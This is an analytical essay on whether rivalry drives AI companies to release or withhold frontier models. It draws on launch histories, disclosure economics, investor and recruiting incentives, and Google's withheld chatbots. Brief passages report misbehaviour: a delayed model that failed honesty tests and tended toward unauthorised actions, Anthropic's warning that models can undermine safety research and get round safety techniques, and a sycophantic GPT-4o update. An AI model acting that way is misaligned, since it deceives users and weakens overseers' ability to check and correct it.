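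Astra's history suggests that OpenAI did not bring its launch forward in response to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI had been publicising the model for a month before Fable 5.1 came out, and had delayed it for the sake of safeguards despite close competition. Fable 5.1 may have affected the choice of launch day, but nothing OpenAI published shows that it did.

Several of that week's launches also gave ordinary customers less than the headlines implied. Most people couldn't use OpenAI's Astra yet (Schoon, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*). Anthropic sold one model under two names. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with full safeguards, while only vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.1, which had looser restraints (Parekh, 2026, *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154*).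 Google released smaller Flash models, and TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* reported that users were losing hope of seeing its next flagship. If competition forced each company to release its best model on a rival's timetable, Google should have had one ready that week or shown why it didn't.

Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, arrived about a month later. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *昨天Gemini 4 Argon，今天Fable 5.5，刚宣布超级智能就上猛料* (2026), it ranked first on 13 of the 18 benchmarks that Google published and beat Astra by almost four points on one software engineering test. Google initially offered it to security researchers, not ordinary users. A company that had fallen behind could thus use published results and a limited release to show that it had caught up, and at least for a while it did not need a public release.

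On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour.

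OpenAI's delay is a clear case of a company missing a planned date with strong rivals close by, but it is an imperfect counterexample to the claim that rivals bring launches forward. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, places the delay within a broader industry push to slow down, which Altman and other leaders had joined. A company that expects its rivals to slow down has less to lose by waiting. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so its customers had a frontier model in the meantime.

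Anthropic had put a similar calculation in writing. When it revised its safety policy, it committed to holding back dangerous models only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which takes the wording from Axios. The company thus stated explicitly, in advance, that the position of rivals can decide whether it waits, and outsiders can compare its later conduct with that statement. The policy does not show why any particular model came out when it did.

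### An earlier date, a stronger model or a new product

A rival can cause a company to release a model sooner, build a better one, or repackage what it already has. The table separates these effects for the main cases.

| Launch | Time gained because of a rival | What was new to the public | The company's best model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Three to four months, if the March plan was firm | Mostly the chat format | No, it had GPT-4 |
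| Bard, 2023 | Unknown | Google's first chatbot open to the public | No, it had PaLM |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Unknown | Speed, free access and, later, voice | Unknown |
| o3-mini, 2025 | None shown | A reasoning model for free users | No, it had o3 |
| GPT-5.2, 2025 | Less than three weeks | Higher ability at professional work | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | None shown; OpenAI delayed it | Higher ability in many fields | Unknown |

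In all three cases where it is known whether the company had a stronger model in-house, it did. This is partly because those models were later released, whereas a stronger model that a company never mentioned would be listed as "unknown" in the last column. The sample is also tiny, and journalists are more likely to investigate launches that look rushed. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a company that has to respond to a rival within weeks will use a model that is cheap to run and nearly finished, and its newest model is usually neither.

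A product can make AI capabilities more visible without adding new ones. Programmers could have learned much of what ChatGPT could do from the models OpenAI already sold, but the wider public and most politicians didn't know about these capabilities. ChatGPT led more people to look at them, without bringing those people closer to the frontier. Perrigo credits it with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years.

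Rivals influence the models themselves more slowly, and that influence is harder to date. Longpre notes that much of the progress now comes from training existing models further and letting them reason for longer, which takes less time than training a new one from scratch. A company can therefore answer a competitor with a somewhat better model within months. Reuters' sources describe two larger shifts. Around late 2024, Amodei moved Anthropic's researchers towards reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, OpenAI put more resources into its coding tool, Codex, after Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code. Both decisions probably gave customers stronger products than they would otherwise have had. They would also have strengthened the companies' internal models, so they don't show that the public got any closer to seeing the companies' best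 capabilities.

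## Investors and recruits as reasons to show what a model can do

Frontier AI companies commit money to chips years before they can earn it back, so they compete for investors as well as customers. By October 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing. Investors, and researchers who take part of their pay in shares, are betting mainly on models that don't exist yet. Both groups want to know whether the company is ahead, and they can only partly judge that from the products already on sale.

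In 2023, Anthropic told prospective investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up, according to documents obtained by TechCrunch. This promises a lead but doesn't commit the company to releasing anything, and a company could even protect its lead by holding back improvements until a competitor came close. Still, investors have to believe in the lead before they pay for it, and an old result in economics suggests that this makes secrecy hard to sustain.

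### Why silence looks bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what is now called the unravelling argument. Both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing. They found that sceptical buyers can force nearly every seller to disclose the product's quality.

Suppose three AI companies have unreleased models of quality 90, 60 and 30. Investors know these three numbers, but not which company has which. Each company can prove its number or stay silent, but cannot fake it.

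Suppose three companies are worth 90, 60 and 30, and investors know these values but not which company has which. If all three stay silent, investors value each at the average, 60. The best company can raise its valuation to 90 by proving its quality, so it does. Investors then value the two silent companies at 45 each, the average of 60 and 30. The middle company can now raise its valuation from 45 to 60 by proving its quality, so it does too. Investors then know that the last company is worth 30, whether or not it speaks.

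The argument holds only if investors can check what a company claims. Otherwise all three companies would claim 90 and investors would ignore them. Investors can check claims about AI in some fields but not others. Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof, but a score that a company measured on its own model is hard to verify without the model. Fraud law discourages outright lies, but a company can still choose the tests on which it looks best.

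Unravelling also requires disclosure to be cheap. If proving quality costs 20, the best company still discloses, because it keeps 70 instead of the 60 it would get if all three stayed silent. But the middle company would keep only 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent, so the unravelling stops there. At a cost of 50, even the best company prefers silence. In AI, the main drawback of disclosure is that rivals learn from it, and this probably hurts the leader most, because it has the most to teach them. Unravelling could therefore fail for the leader's model, the one the public would most like to know about.

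Finally, investors must know that the company has something to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 how much depends on this. Take one company whose model is equally likely to be a 90, a 60 or a 30, and suppose there is only an even chance that the company has any test results yet. Investors would value a company without results at the average, 60. Now a company that has tested its model and found a 30 can pass for one that is still waiting. If only such companies and those without results stay silent, investors should value a silent company at

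(½ × 60 + ⅙ × 30) ÷ (½ + ⅙) = 52.5,

which is far better than 30. AI companies run many experiments that outsiders never hear of, so this condition often fails. However, its failure mostly protects companies with disappointing models, since those with impressive ones still gain by speaking.

The harm from disclosure matters more for whether the public sees the strongest models, and it depends on how a company discloses. Rivals can distil a model if the company sells access to it. A single published proof shows them that the problem was within reach and perhaps something about the method, but gives them little to distil. A company that wants to impress investors should therefore prefer showing results to releasing the model.

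### Displays without access

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model that ordinary customers could not use. It let the ARC Prize Foundation test the model on private visual puzzles from the foundation's own benchmark. The model solved 75.7% of them, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. Outsiders had less reason to trust the 25% that OpenAI reported on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because OpenAI had measured that score itself. It later emerged that the company had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems.

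Even the independent score from December showed little about the product customers would get, though it did show what OpenAI could do with a large budget. When o3 went on general sale in April 2025, the foundation tested it again and measured 53% at the medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, measured about 10% for the version on sale, though it noted that OpenAI might have used more computing or a different selection of problems.

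In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could check them. The official judges graded Google's entry but not OpenAI's, which was graded by three former medallists whom OpenAI had recruited. Readers also had to trust OpenAI that the model had worked without outside tools and within the contest's time limits. Acharya and Delaney could cite this hidden model only because OpenAI had announced it, and even then readers could not tell from the proofs how good it was at, for example, designing weapons.

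OpenAI went much further on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such checking. Outsiders also had some idea of how often the model failed, which they had lacked for Astra's ten solutions in August. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) put the number of problems OpenAI had tried at about 4,000, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

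A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed a month later. It came from work with an AI model that the public could not use, but mathematicians could check the proof without the model. They cannot tell from the proof alone how much human guidance the model needed.

Each of these displays put a lower limit on what a model could do. That limit became much harder to dispute between 2024 and 2026, as the evidence moved from test scores to proofs that anyone could examine. Mathematics is unusually well suited to such displays because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A company can't show as clearly that its model gives good business advice, and it has little reason to show investors that the model sometimes deceives users. The public is therefore likely to see mainly the abilities that are flattering and easy to check.

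It is hard to tell how much these displays had to do with raising money. OpenAI announced a $40 billion investment on March 31, 2025, more than three months after it had shown o3 and about two weeks before it put the model on general sale. This timing is consistent with a display being enough for investors, but subscribers to OpenAI's research tool already had a version of o3 by then, and investors could also look at ChatGPT's very large number of users. Displays also impress customers, governments and potential recruits, so a company would have reason to announce a solution to a famous problem even if it needed no more money.

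### Billions for a company with no product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised billions of dollars while showing the public little of its work, which suggests that investors don't always assume the worst of silent companies. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they said from the start that they would not let revenue targets or product launches distract them. Within three months it had raised $1 billion. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) puts its total funding at more than $7 billion and notes that it had not yet released any notable model or research paper.

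The first billion is the hardest part to reconcile with the unravelling argument, since a three-month-old company can't have had much to show even in private. Investors seem to have relied on reputation. Sutskever had helped to create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current era of AI, and Reuters attributes SSI's high profile to his record of predicting the next big thing. In the example's terms, investors already had a reason to put Sutskever's company near 90, so it lost little by staying silent. A founder without such a record would probably have to show more.

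SSI later showed its research to Nvidia, but not to the public. In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, invested what Bloomberg valued at several billion dollars. Nvidia said it invested "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". SSI said only that its research had become "worth scaling" and that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. This is roughly what Grossman and Milgrom would predict, with a company proving its quality to a sceptical buyer, but the public learned only that Nvidia had liked the research.

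Even that is weaker evidence than it seems. Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both sell chips to SSI as well as investing in it. They may recover some of their money through those sales even if the research fails, so they have less need to be sceptical than an ordinary shareholder. Nvidia also has an interest in praising a company it has just invested in.

However, SSI has raised far less than the leaders. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before it went public, which is roughly twenty times SSI's $7 billion. Perhaps investors will risk a few billion dollars on a famous founder and a private demonstration, but want to see products and revenue before they commit a hundred billion. Or perhaps SSI needed less because it has no customers to serve. With only one such company, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

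Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that SSI might soon show its first model. Investor pressure would not necessarily be the reason for an unveiling, since Nvidia had already invested by then and Sutskever had separately come to see more value in gradual release.

### What Anthropic's listing revealed

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, so it can't rely on private showings alone. It can be sued if the prospectus leaves out important facts that the law requires. Anthropic's listing in 2026 was therefore a good test of whether the stock market could lead a company to disclose unreleased models.

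Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft IPO filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1. It filed the public version on October 26, which Anthropic (2026) described as a step towards listing on Nasdaq. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*.

US law requires a company to publish only some of what investors would like to know. This includes its main risks and, where it is important to understanding the business, the progress of new or improved products. The company must also add whatever is needed to keep its statements from misleading people. No rule requires a list of internal models, their test results or the dates on which staff began using them. A model that a company never intends to sell arguably isn't a product in development, although it might still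 matter to investors if it greatly speeds up research.

In its S-1, Anthropic did disclose that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, according to passages quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company warned that misaligned behaviour by these models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of future models. It also warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at getting round some safety techniques. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

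That information is valuable to anyone trying to judge how much companies gain by keeping computing power for research. It is more credible than a remark in an interview because a company faces legal risk for what it says in a prospectus. The warnings Nolan quotes show that internal models matter a great deal to Anthropic, but they include no scores and no names of unreleased models, so readers can't tell how good those models are.

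Anthropic had already disclosed one of them on August 14, ten weeks before the public filing, when it described an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report, a periodic account of the dangers of its models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and staff used it heavily alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. So the most specific disclosure about an unreleased model that summer came from safety reporting, and the need to raise money doesn't obviously explain it.

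The prospectus's length can also mislead. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic spent 69,800 of its 240,000 words on risk, but those pages deal with harms as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, who runs a register of AI harms, wants the company to publish a second statement about the harms to everyone else. Capabilities could go unreported for the same reason. A lawyer drafting a prospectus might reasonably leave out an internal model's alarming ability if it was unlikely to affect the share price, however much a government would want to know about it.

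Investors did not seem to mind that Anthropic had withheld a model. When it declared Mythos too dangerous for public release in April, the company was valued at around $380 billion and was reportedly preparing to list. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested at the time that this unusual decision could benefit the company in the long run. Seven months later it completed the largest listing in history. Investors could judge it by the impressive results it had published for Mythos and by the other models it was selling. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had released Mythos at once, but the episode makes it hard to argue that investors penalize a company simply for withholding a model.

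A stock market listing may make a company slightly more open over time. Anthropic now has to report every quarter. Regulation FD, a US rule, also stops listed companies from giving important unpublished information to selected investors without making it public. But the rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, so a listed company could still give a private showing like the one SSI gave Nvidia.

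### What recruits want to see

Few people know how to build frontier models, and they can choose between employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using this to influence other companies. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. According to the essay, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

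This is a chief executive's account of Anthropic's own good influence, and it names neither the practices nor the rivals. But the mechanism is plausible, and in principle it could push companies towards showing more, since Amodei lists sharing detailed analyses of risks with the public among the habits Anthropic hopes others will copy. Competition for staff could equally push them towards showing less, if the best candidates admire a company for holding back a dangerous model.

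There is better evidence that researchers like to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist received and found that employers who let them publish tended to offer lower salaries. Apple seems to have learned that AI researchers also value publishing. It was known for forbidding them to publish, and Bloomberg reported in 2015 that this secrecy was hurting its hiring. In December 2016, its new head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced that they could publish.

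Competition for customers can outweigh researchers' preference for publishing their work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying its most commercially valuable papers by six months to avoid helping rivals. One former employee said that stricter reviews of papers had contributed to some departures.

Publishing is also neither the only nor the main reason researchers stay at a lab. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff over two years and Meta only 64%, although Meta published widely and released the weights of its Llama models. The two companies also differ in pay, management and employees' faith in the mission, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of openness alone. And a lab can publish many papers on methods without revealing what its best model can do.

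The clearest case of researchers leaving because a company would not release their work is that of Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who built a chatbot at Google years before ChatGPT and pressed the company to release it. Google refused, citing safety among other reasons, and in 2021 they left to found Character.AI, which launched its own chatbot. In 2024 Google agreed to a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion that brought both back. That sum is a rough indication of what withholding the chatbot cost Google, though it also paid for a licence to Character.AI's technology.

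Shazeer and De Freitas wanted people to use the chatbot, understandably, because they had built it themselves. For candidates from outside, by contrast, a company can demonstrate an unreleased model in an interview under a confidentiality agreement, and friends on the staff may already have hinted at what it can do. Those who take the job can work with the model every day, and for some researchers, the fact that nobody outside can use it may be a reason to join.

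## What a developer without close rivals would do

Google could turn down Shazeer and De Freitas partly because no competitor was selling a chatbot as good as theirs. Google before ChatGPT is therefore the closest thing AI has had to a test of the companion claim that a developer without rivals can keep its best systems to itself. Economists had been arguing about a similar question since the 1960s.

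### The replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a monopolist and a competitive industry stand to gain from an invention that lowers costs. A monopolist earns a profit, P, with its old method. If the invention would raise that profit to P′, the monopolist gains only P′ − P. An inventor in a competitive industry has no such profit to lose and can collect all of P′ if the improvement is big enough. With smaller improvements the inventor collects less, but still more than the monopolist would gain. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits Jean Tirole with naming this difference the "replacement effect", because the monopolist's new profit replaces its old one.

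Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a month from its current AI model and would earn 130 from a better one it has already built. Launching the better model would cost 50 a month in safeguards and in chips taken from research. A newcomer with the same model and no old product would launch, because it would earn 130 and make 80 a month after costs. The monopolist would wait, because its revenue would rise by only 30 and launching would leave it 20 a month worse off.

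However, a monopolist that shelves a better product also gives up revenue. If launching cost only 20, the company in the example would lose 10 a month by waiting. Arrow compared incentives to invent, where the expected gain has to cover the cost of the research. A company with a finished model has already paid for the research, so even a small gain justifies releasing it. The replacement effect can therefore explain why modest costs or risks deter a monopolist from launching, but not why it would shelve a better product that costs nothing to launch. It would do that only if the new product earned less than the old one. If customers preferred the new model but it brought in only 80 a month, perhaps because it carried fewer advertisements, the monopolist would lose 20 a month by launching it.

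The monopolist may even gain more from an invention than a competitor would. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a later paper, finds that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make an old one. In its model, a company that sells both products gains more from the new one than a company that must compete with the old one's seller, if and only if the new product is better. A monopolist can set the two prices together, whereas a competitor selling the old product would cut its price to keep customers. New AI models are usually better than old ones, so the reversal could well apply to them.

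Arrow's monopolist is also more secure than any AI company has been, because barriers keep everyone else out of its market. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly, which newcomers could end with their own inventions, to be closer to competition. Shapiro similarly emphasises whether a company can gain or protect profitable sales by offering customers more. By that standard, a lone seller that fears a newcomer still has a reason to release new capabilities.

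### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

In January 2020, Adiwardana and Luong introduced Meena, a Google chatbot, in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Crowd workers judged whether each of its replies made sense and was specific to the conversation. Meena scored 79% on the combined measure, against 86% for an average person, and beat the other chatbots tested by a wide margin. Google did not offer a public demonstration, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias.

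The team behind Meena wanted at least a limited release. Google's leaders refused, saying the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to a former product manager quoted in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Fox Business. In May 2021 Pichai presented Meena's successor, LaMDA, in two prerecorded conversations, where it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Consumers could try a limited version from August 2022 in an app called AI Test Kitchen, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, later said LaMDA "was ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*.

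Google published papers and posts about these models, so anyone who followed AI knew they existed. It disclosed Meena's size, training data and scores but withheld access. Adiwardana and Luong acknowledged that the scores did not cover factual accuracy, and outsiders could not measure it themselves.

Google's executives cited safety and reputation as reasons for their caution. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo explained that a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products, whereas a small startup had little to lose.

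At the trial of its lawsuit over Google's dominance of search, the US Justice Department argued that Google had held back generative AI for another reason, the fear of losing its search monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). As evidence, the department pointed to how quickly Google produced AI tools once Microsoft had moved. Google's head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified that the company had kept the technology "behind the covers" because of concerns about "factuality and toxicity".

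The Journal's sources, who included current and former employees, said that executives worried about Google's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. A chatbot could hurt that business by answering questions that people would otherwise have typed into the search engine, or by making mistakes that damaged Google's reputation. Of these two risks, only the loss of searches is the replacement effect. It is doubtful that executives foresaw that loss as early as 2020, since even at the trial in late 2023 no witness testified that generative AI posed a near-term threat to search engines, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025).

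Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave a simpler explanation two years after the trial. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and that it had underinvested and not taken the technology seriously enough. This admission is embarrassing for a founder, which makes it more credible, but it also fits Google's defence in court.

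Most of these reasons could also have stopped a company with rivals, and only the threat to search revenue was specific to Google. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse, and Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, though neither company dominated any market. Meta, which had no search engine to protect, took down its science model Galactica in November 2022 after three days of public criticism.

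Microsoft was also a huge company with a reputation to lose. It had withdrawn a chatbot named Tay in 2016 after users goaded the bot into supporting Hitler, but it still put a chatbot into Bing in February 2023. Bing had a small share of the search market, so Microsoft had more searches to gain than to lose, and the replacement effect would predict that it would move first. The effect also fits Google's use of AI in its own search engine. Google had been adding machine learning there since 2015, according to testimony that Alba and Nylen describe, and this improved the old product without replacing it.

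Google's change of course is the best evidence that the lack of a rival had mattered. Its models were still inventing facts when it announced Bard in February 2023. The company told the Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. Google had withheld LaMDA because of such faults, but it accepted them once people could use ChatGPT. Still, Google might have released a chatbot soon without that pressure. A former employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had planned to release LaMDA fully at the end of 2022.

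Rivalry also made Google publish less. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Dean announced restrictions on publishing AI research after ChatGPT's success, and that one employee said OpenAI had been "beating us at our own game". Outsiders could hardly use Google's chatbots before ChatGPT. Competition gave them access to one, but they could now read less about how Google built it.

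Google is an imperfect test of the companion claim because it dominated search, not AI. A company that dominated AI might have no older business to protect, and selling its models might be its main source of income.

### Technologies that a monopolist and a spy agency withheld

In the early 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Labs, built a machine that answered the telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, and its managers kept the invention from customers. In 1993 the historian Mark Clark reconstructed the story from company archives and found that the managers feared people would use the telephone less if anyone could record a call. Hardly anyone outside AT&T knew about this early work for about 60 years.

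By contrast, Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, and AT&T began licensing it to other companies in 1952. The transistor could improve telephone exchanges without threatening the telephone, and AT&T was also facing an antitrust suit at the time. The monopolist's choice to hide or share an invention therefore depended partly on how the invention would affect its existing business.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, AT&T owned the network and forbade customers to connect other companies' equipment, so those companies could hardly sell answering machines either. An AI company has no such power over its customers. Second, a new model usually does the old one's job better, while the answering machine seemed likely to make AT&T's main product less attractive.

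GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, hid an invention for non-commercial reasons. In 1970 its employee James Ellis showed that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and in 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it. GCHQ revealed this work only in 1997, but American academics published the idea in 1976 and a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977. The secrecy hid GCHQ's achievement for more than 20 years but delayed public access to the technology by only about four.

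A hidden AI model might stay ahead of the public for longer than secret work on public-key cryptography did, because a frontier model requires an enormous number of chips, while a few mathematicians could rediscover public-key cryptography with little more than pencil and paper. But the chips would also make an AI project's existence harder to hide, even if outsiders didn't know what its models could do.

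### Four kinds of dominance

A dominant developer could be a company with a long lead, the only commercial seller, a government project, or a country's leading developer with rivals abroad. Each would have different reasons to release its models.

A company with a long lead still has competitors, but their products are much weaker. It would lose few customers by withholding its best model, and releasing the model would teach competitors a great deal, so in the earlier decision rule L is small and D is large. For the monopolist that could charge high prices, release brought in 250 a month and cost 200. If that company also had distant rivals, release would keep another 20 from going to them but teach them something worth 100. Release would then bring in 270 and cost 300, so the company would withhold. A long lead could therefore be worse for visibility than a complete monopoly. Such a lead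 may not last, though. Arrow pointed out that using information productively tends to reveal some of it, and that employees who change jobs carry it with them.

The only commercial seller can charge a high price, but sales of each new model mostly replace sales of its last one. It would probably still release improvements, but later and less often than a company with close rivals, and it might not release its best model.

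Taxes can fund a government project, so revenue matters much less to it. It may have other reasons to share, such as economic growth or public support, but it can do so without sharing its best technology. Until May 2000, for example, the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate and kept the precise one for its own use. The sharing rules that Forethought suggests for a single AI project would likewise cover nearly state-of-the-art models, so the project could keep its best model internal.

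A developer with no rivals in its own country may still have rivals abroad. If the developers compete for customers, it has much the same reason to release its models as a company with rivals at home, because customers have to be able to use a model before they will pay for it. If their governments compete for military advantage, secrecy becomes more attractive, because an army can benefit from a model that nobody else has seen. A public model could also help the other side's military, including by giving it something to copy.

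Fear of attack is another reason for secrecy. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI might try to sabotage or bomb the rival's project first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists concealing facilities among the possible defences, but he also lists transparency, as a way to reassure the rival that it need not attack. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, considers uncertainty about the other side's abilities the main danger and argues that a faster, more transparent race could be safer.

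Rival states might thus agree to show each other something, but each would find it hard to check that the other was showing everything. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that military and civilian AI are so similar that verification would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. The two governments could also keep whatever they showed each other secret from the public.

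## Iterative deployment and whether it depends on rivals

A developer without rivals might still release its models if it thought that doing so made AI safer. OpenAI says that release usually does make AI safer, and its policy of iterative deployment is to release successively stronger models so that society and the company can learn from each one. If OpenAI would do this even without competitors, what the public sees of frontier AI depends less on rivalry than the argument from competition suggests.

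### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI had trained four sizes but published only the smallest, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published the next size in May, the third in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

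OpenAI used the time in between to check whether its fears were justified. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text the models had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the next size down at 6.72, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. The company also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

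OpenAI had no product at the time, so it had no customers to lose by waiting. But other researchers limited what the delay could achieve. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size model, and by November Google had released a larger language model, T5.

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the delay as an example of "outsized caution" from when the company expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

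Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that GPT-2's gradual release already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. He seems right about the procedure, since OpenAI released the model in four steps and studied the effects along the way. If GPT-2 is an example of iterative deployment, a company can follow that philosophy while keeping its best model back for nine months.

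### The reasons for gradual release

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's fullest account of iterative deployment, gives several reasons for releasing models. Some of these reasons would weaken more than others if OpenAI had no rivals.

One reason for iterative deployment is that society needs time to adapt. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, lets the economy adjust, and lets governments write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. A company without rivals could care about this just as much, and could act on it more easily, because no competitor would release a much stronger model before society had got used to the last one.

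However, this reason concerns the size of the steps between public releases, rather than how far the public is behind. Suppose a company's internal models improve by two points a month on some scale, and it releases a new one every three months. Each release is then six points better than the last. If the company releases every model a year late, the steps are still six points, but its best internal model is always at least 24 points ahead of its best public one. Such a company would give society a gradual transition while keeping a year of progress to itself.

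OpenAI also wants to learn from real use, which can reveal faults that tests miss. In April 2025, for example, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's tests and in trials with a small share of users. Patel argues more generally that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them.

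A year's delay would be a serious problem for this purpose, because lessons from an old model may not apply to the newest one. OpenAI describes what it learns from earlier models as useful but not definitive. A company without rivals would still want its products to work, so it would have some reason to learn from real use, but it could get many of the lessons from its own staff and a few selected customers. The wider public would mainly add variety, including attempts at misuse that the staff had not thought of. Close rivals also leave less time for learning. For example, GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which is not long to study how millions of people use a model and apply the lessons to its successor.

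The third reason is that small steps are safer for the developer. If a company goes straight from a weak system to an extremely powerful one, its safety methods have to work the first time, on something unlike anything it has handled. OpenAI wanted to avoid a "one shot to get it right" situation by deploying less powerful versions first. A developer without rivals would have as much to fear from such a failure. But it could take the small steps internally, so this reason supports gradual development, and supports public release only where the public would find something the staff could not.

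In the same text, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the harms came to outweigh the benefits, and it gave "accelerating an unsafe race" as one example of such harms. A company following the doctrine could therefore withhold a model because it had close competitors.

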